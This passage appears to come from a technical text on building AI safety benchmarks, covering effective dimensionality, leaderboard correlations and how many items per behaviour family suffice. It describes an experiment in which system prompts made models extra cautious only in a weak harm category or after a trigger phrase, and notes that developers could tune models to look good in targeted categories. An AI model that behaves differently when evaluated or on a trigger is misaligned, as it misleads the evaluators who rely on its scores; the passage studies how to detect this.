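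Outside criteria are hard to obtain, and correlations with them are imprecise when there are few models. With ten deployed models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. User complaints are one possible criterion, but they miss harms that users don't notice. Some researchers use rankings from human votes on chatbot answers, but Mandujano Reyes couldn't because several of the twelve models had disappeared from the public voting sites. Builders who want to compare their benchmark with outside data should save that data when they calibrate the items.

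### Effective dimensionality

Curators can also ask how many separate ways the models differ across a set of benchmarks or families. The earlier effective number of families counted content labels, whereas effective dimensionality is based on the correlations between scores:

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each one measures how much of the variation between models lies along one of several uncorrelated directions. For k benchmarks, the effective dimensionality ranges from 1 when they are perfectly correlated (one λ is k and the others are 0) to k when they are uncorrelated (every λ is 1). In the safety pool, the three traits have eigenvalues of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.3, so their effective dimensionality is 3²/3.98, or about 2.3.

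An equivalent formula needs no eigenvalues:

effective dimensionality = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average squared correlation)

In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) estimated the effective dimensionality of three public leaderboards, first for all the models and then for the half with the best average scores. The typical correlations in the table follow from the second formula.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Models (all, top half) | Effective dimensionality (all, top half) | Typical correlation (all, top half) |
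|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 458, 229 | 1.9, 2.9 | 0.66, 0.47 |
| Extended version | 12 | 295, 148 | 2.1, 4.8 | 0.65, 0.37 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37, 19 | 2.6, 4.7 | 0.53, 0.28 |

For the leading models, then, 6 to 12 benchmarks measured the equivalent of about three to five independent things.

These estimates come from a single-author preprint and should be read with some caution. The three leaderboards are not independent, since the extended version contains all six benchmarks from the first. The LiveBench figure for leading models uses only 19 models. With so few, seven unrelated benchmarks would give an estimate of about 5.2 rather than 7, because their scores would correlate somewhat by chance. The estimate also can't exceed the number of benchmarks. On a wider set of 31 benchmarks and 49 models, Wang found an effective dimensionality of 7.1, which fell to 5.7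 for the leading models.

Independent support is limited. According to Wang, a concurrent paper, *BenchScope*, also found low dimensionality. The safety results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allow a rough check from different data. Their eight benchmarks have an effective dimensionality of about 3 to 3.5 if the shares of variance that their three factors explained are close to the eigenvalue shares. Common benchmark suites therefore seem to measure far fewer things than they have parts, but the exact number depends on the suite and the models.

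A curator can calculate the figure from family scores before and after selection. A large drop suggests that the retained items are more alike. A high value is harder to interpret, because a benchmark with random scores would also raise it. Like factor analysis, the measure can't reveal a family that nobody has written items for.

### Whether correlated behaviours can stand in for one another

If models that do well on one behaviour also do well on others, a small sample might give evaluators most of the information they need, and there is evidence for this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used ten adaptively chosen items to recover the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Wang compared rankings from accuracy benchmarks, human votes and language-model judges, and found an average correlation of 0.75, though each comparison included only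 10 to 31 models. The pattern also seems to last over time. When Wang divided the extended leaderboard into four periods and chose a few benchmarks to represent each, those benchmarks kept 93% to 97% of their coverage of the score variation in the other periods.

The opposing view is that these correlations are specific to the models tested. When small and large models are tested together, the large ones tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on very different tasks correlate. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data appears to be a stand-in for model size. Such a correlation does little to help an evaluator choose between two large models.

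In Wang's leaderboard data, too, typical correlations fell sharply among the leading models. But selecting models by average score narrows their range and so weakens correlations, even if the abilities are linked in the same way at every level. The drop therefore doesn't show that abilities are linked differently among the leading models. Wang also repeatedly split the twelve benchmarks into two random halves, and in 92% of 500 trials the top model on one half was not first on the other. First place can therefore depend on which benchmarks are used. The result is weaker evidence of separate abilities, because the top two of the 148 models were almost tied, and small errors would also have changed the leader often.

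Deliberate changes to a model provide clearer evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models especially cautious during an evaluation. When the instruction applied to every request, estimated refusal strictness rose by a median of 1.69 units, where the standard deviation across models is about 1. When it applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, the typical rise was 0.24 to 0.35. A developer could similarly train a model to behave well in one category while barely changing its overall score. The experiment used prompts rather than training, so it shows that behaviour in one category can change separately, but not how often training causes this.

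The same study found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test couldn't separate on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in each pair still scored differently on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the suite. Some of this difference is noise, because a model doesn't always repeat its own answers. Even so, two models with matching scores can fail on different requests, which may matter a great deal to someone deploying one of them.

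On balance, correlations justify using fewer items within a well-tested family, especially for ranking similar models. They are a poor reason to leave out a family whose failures matter, because evaluators most need to find the models that depart from the usual pattern.

The person-fit statistic can help find such models. It measures how unlikely a model's whole pattern of responses is, given its estimated trait. In the experiment with cautious prompts, it flagged at least 80% of the runs in which the instruction was selective, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. The statistic can only work if the retained set includes items from the affected category.

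A few items per family may be enough to catch a large departure. Suppose a model's predicted pass rate on some family, based on its other scores, is 90%, but its true rate is 30%. With five independent items, there is about an 84% chance that it will pass no more than two. A model with a true rate of 90% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. Five items are too few to estimate the true rate, but the builders can use the results to decide where to write more items.
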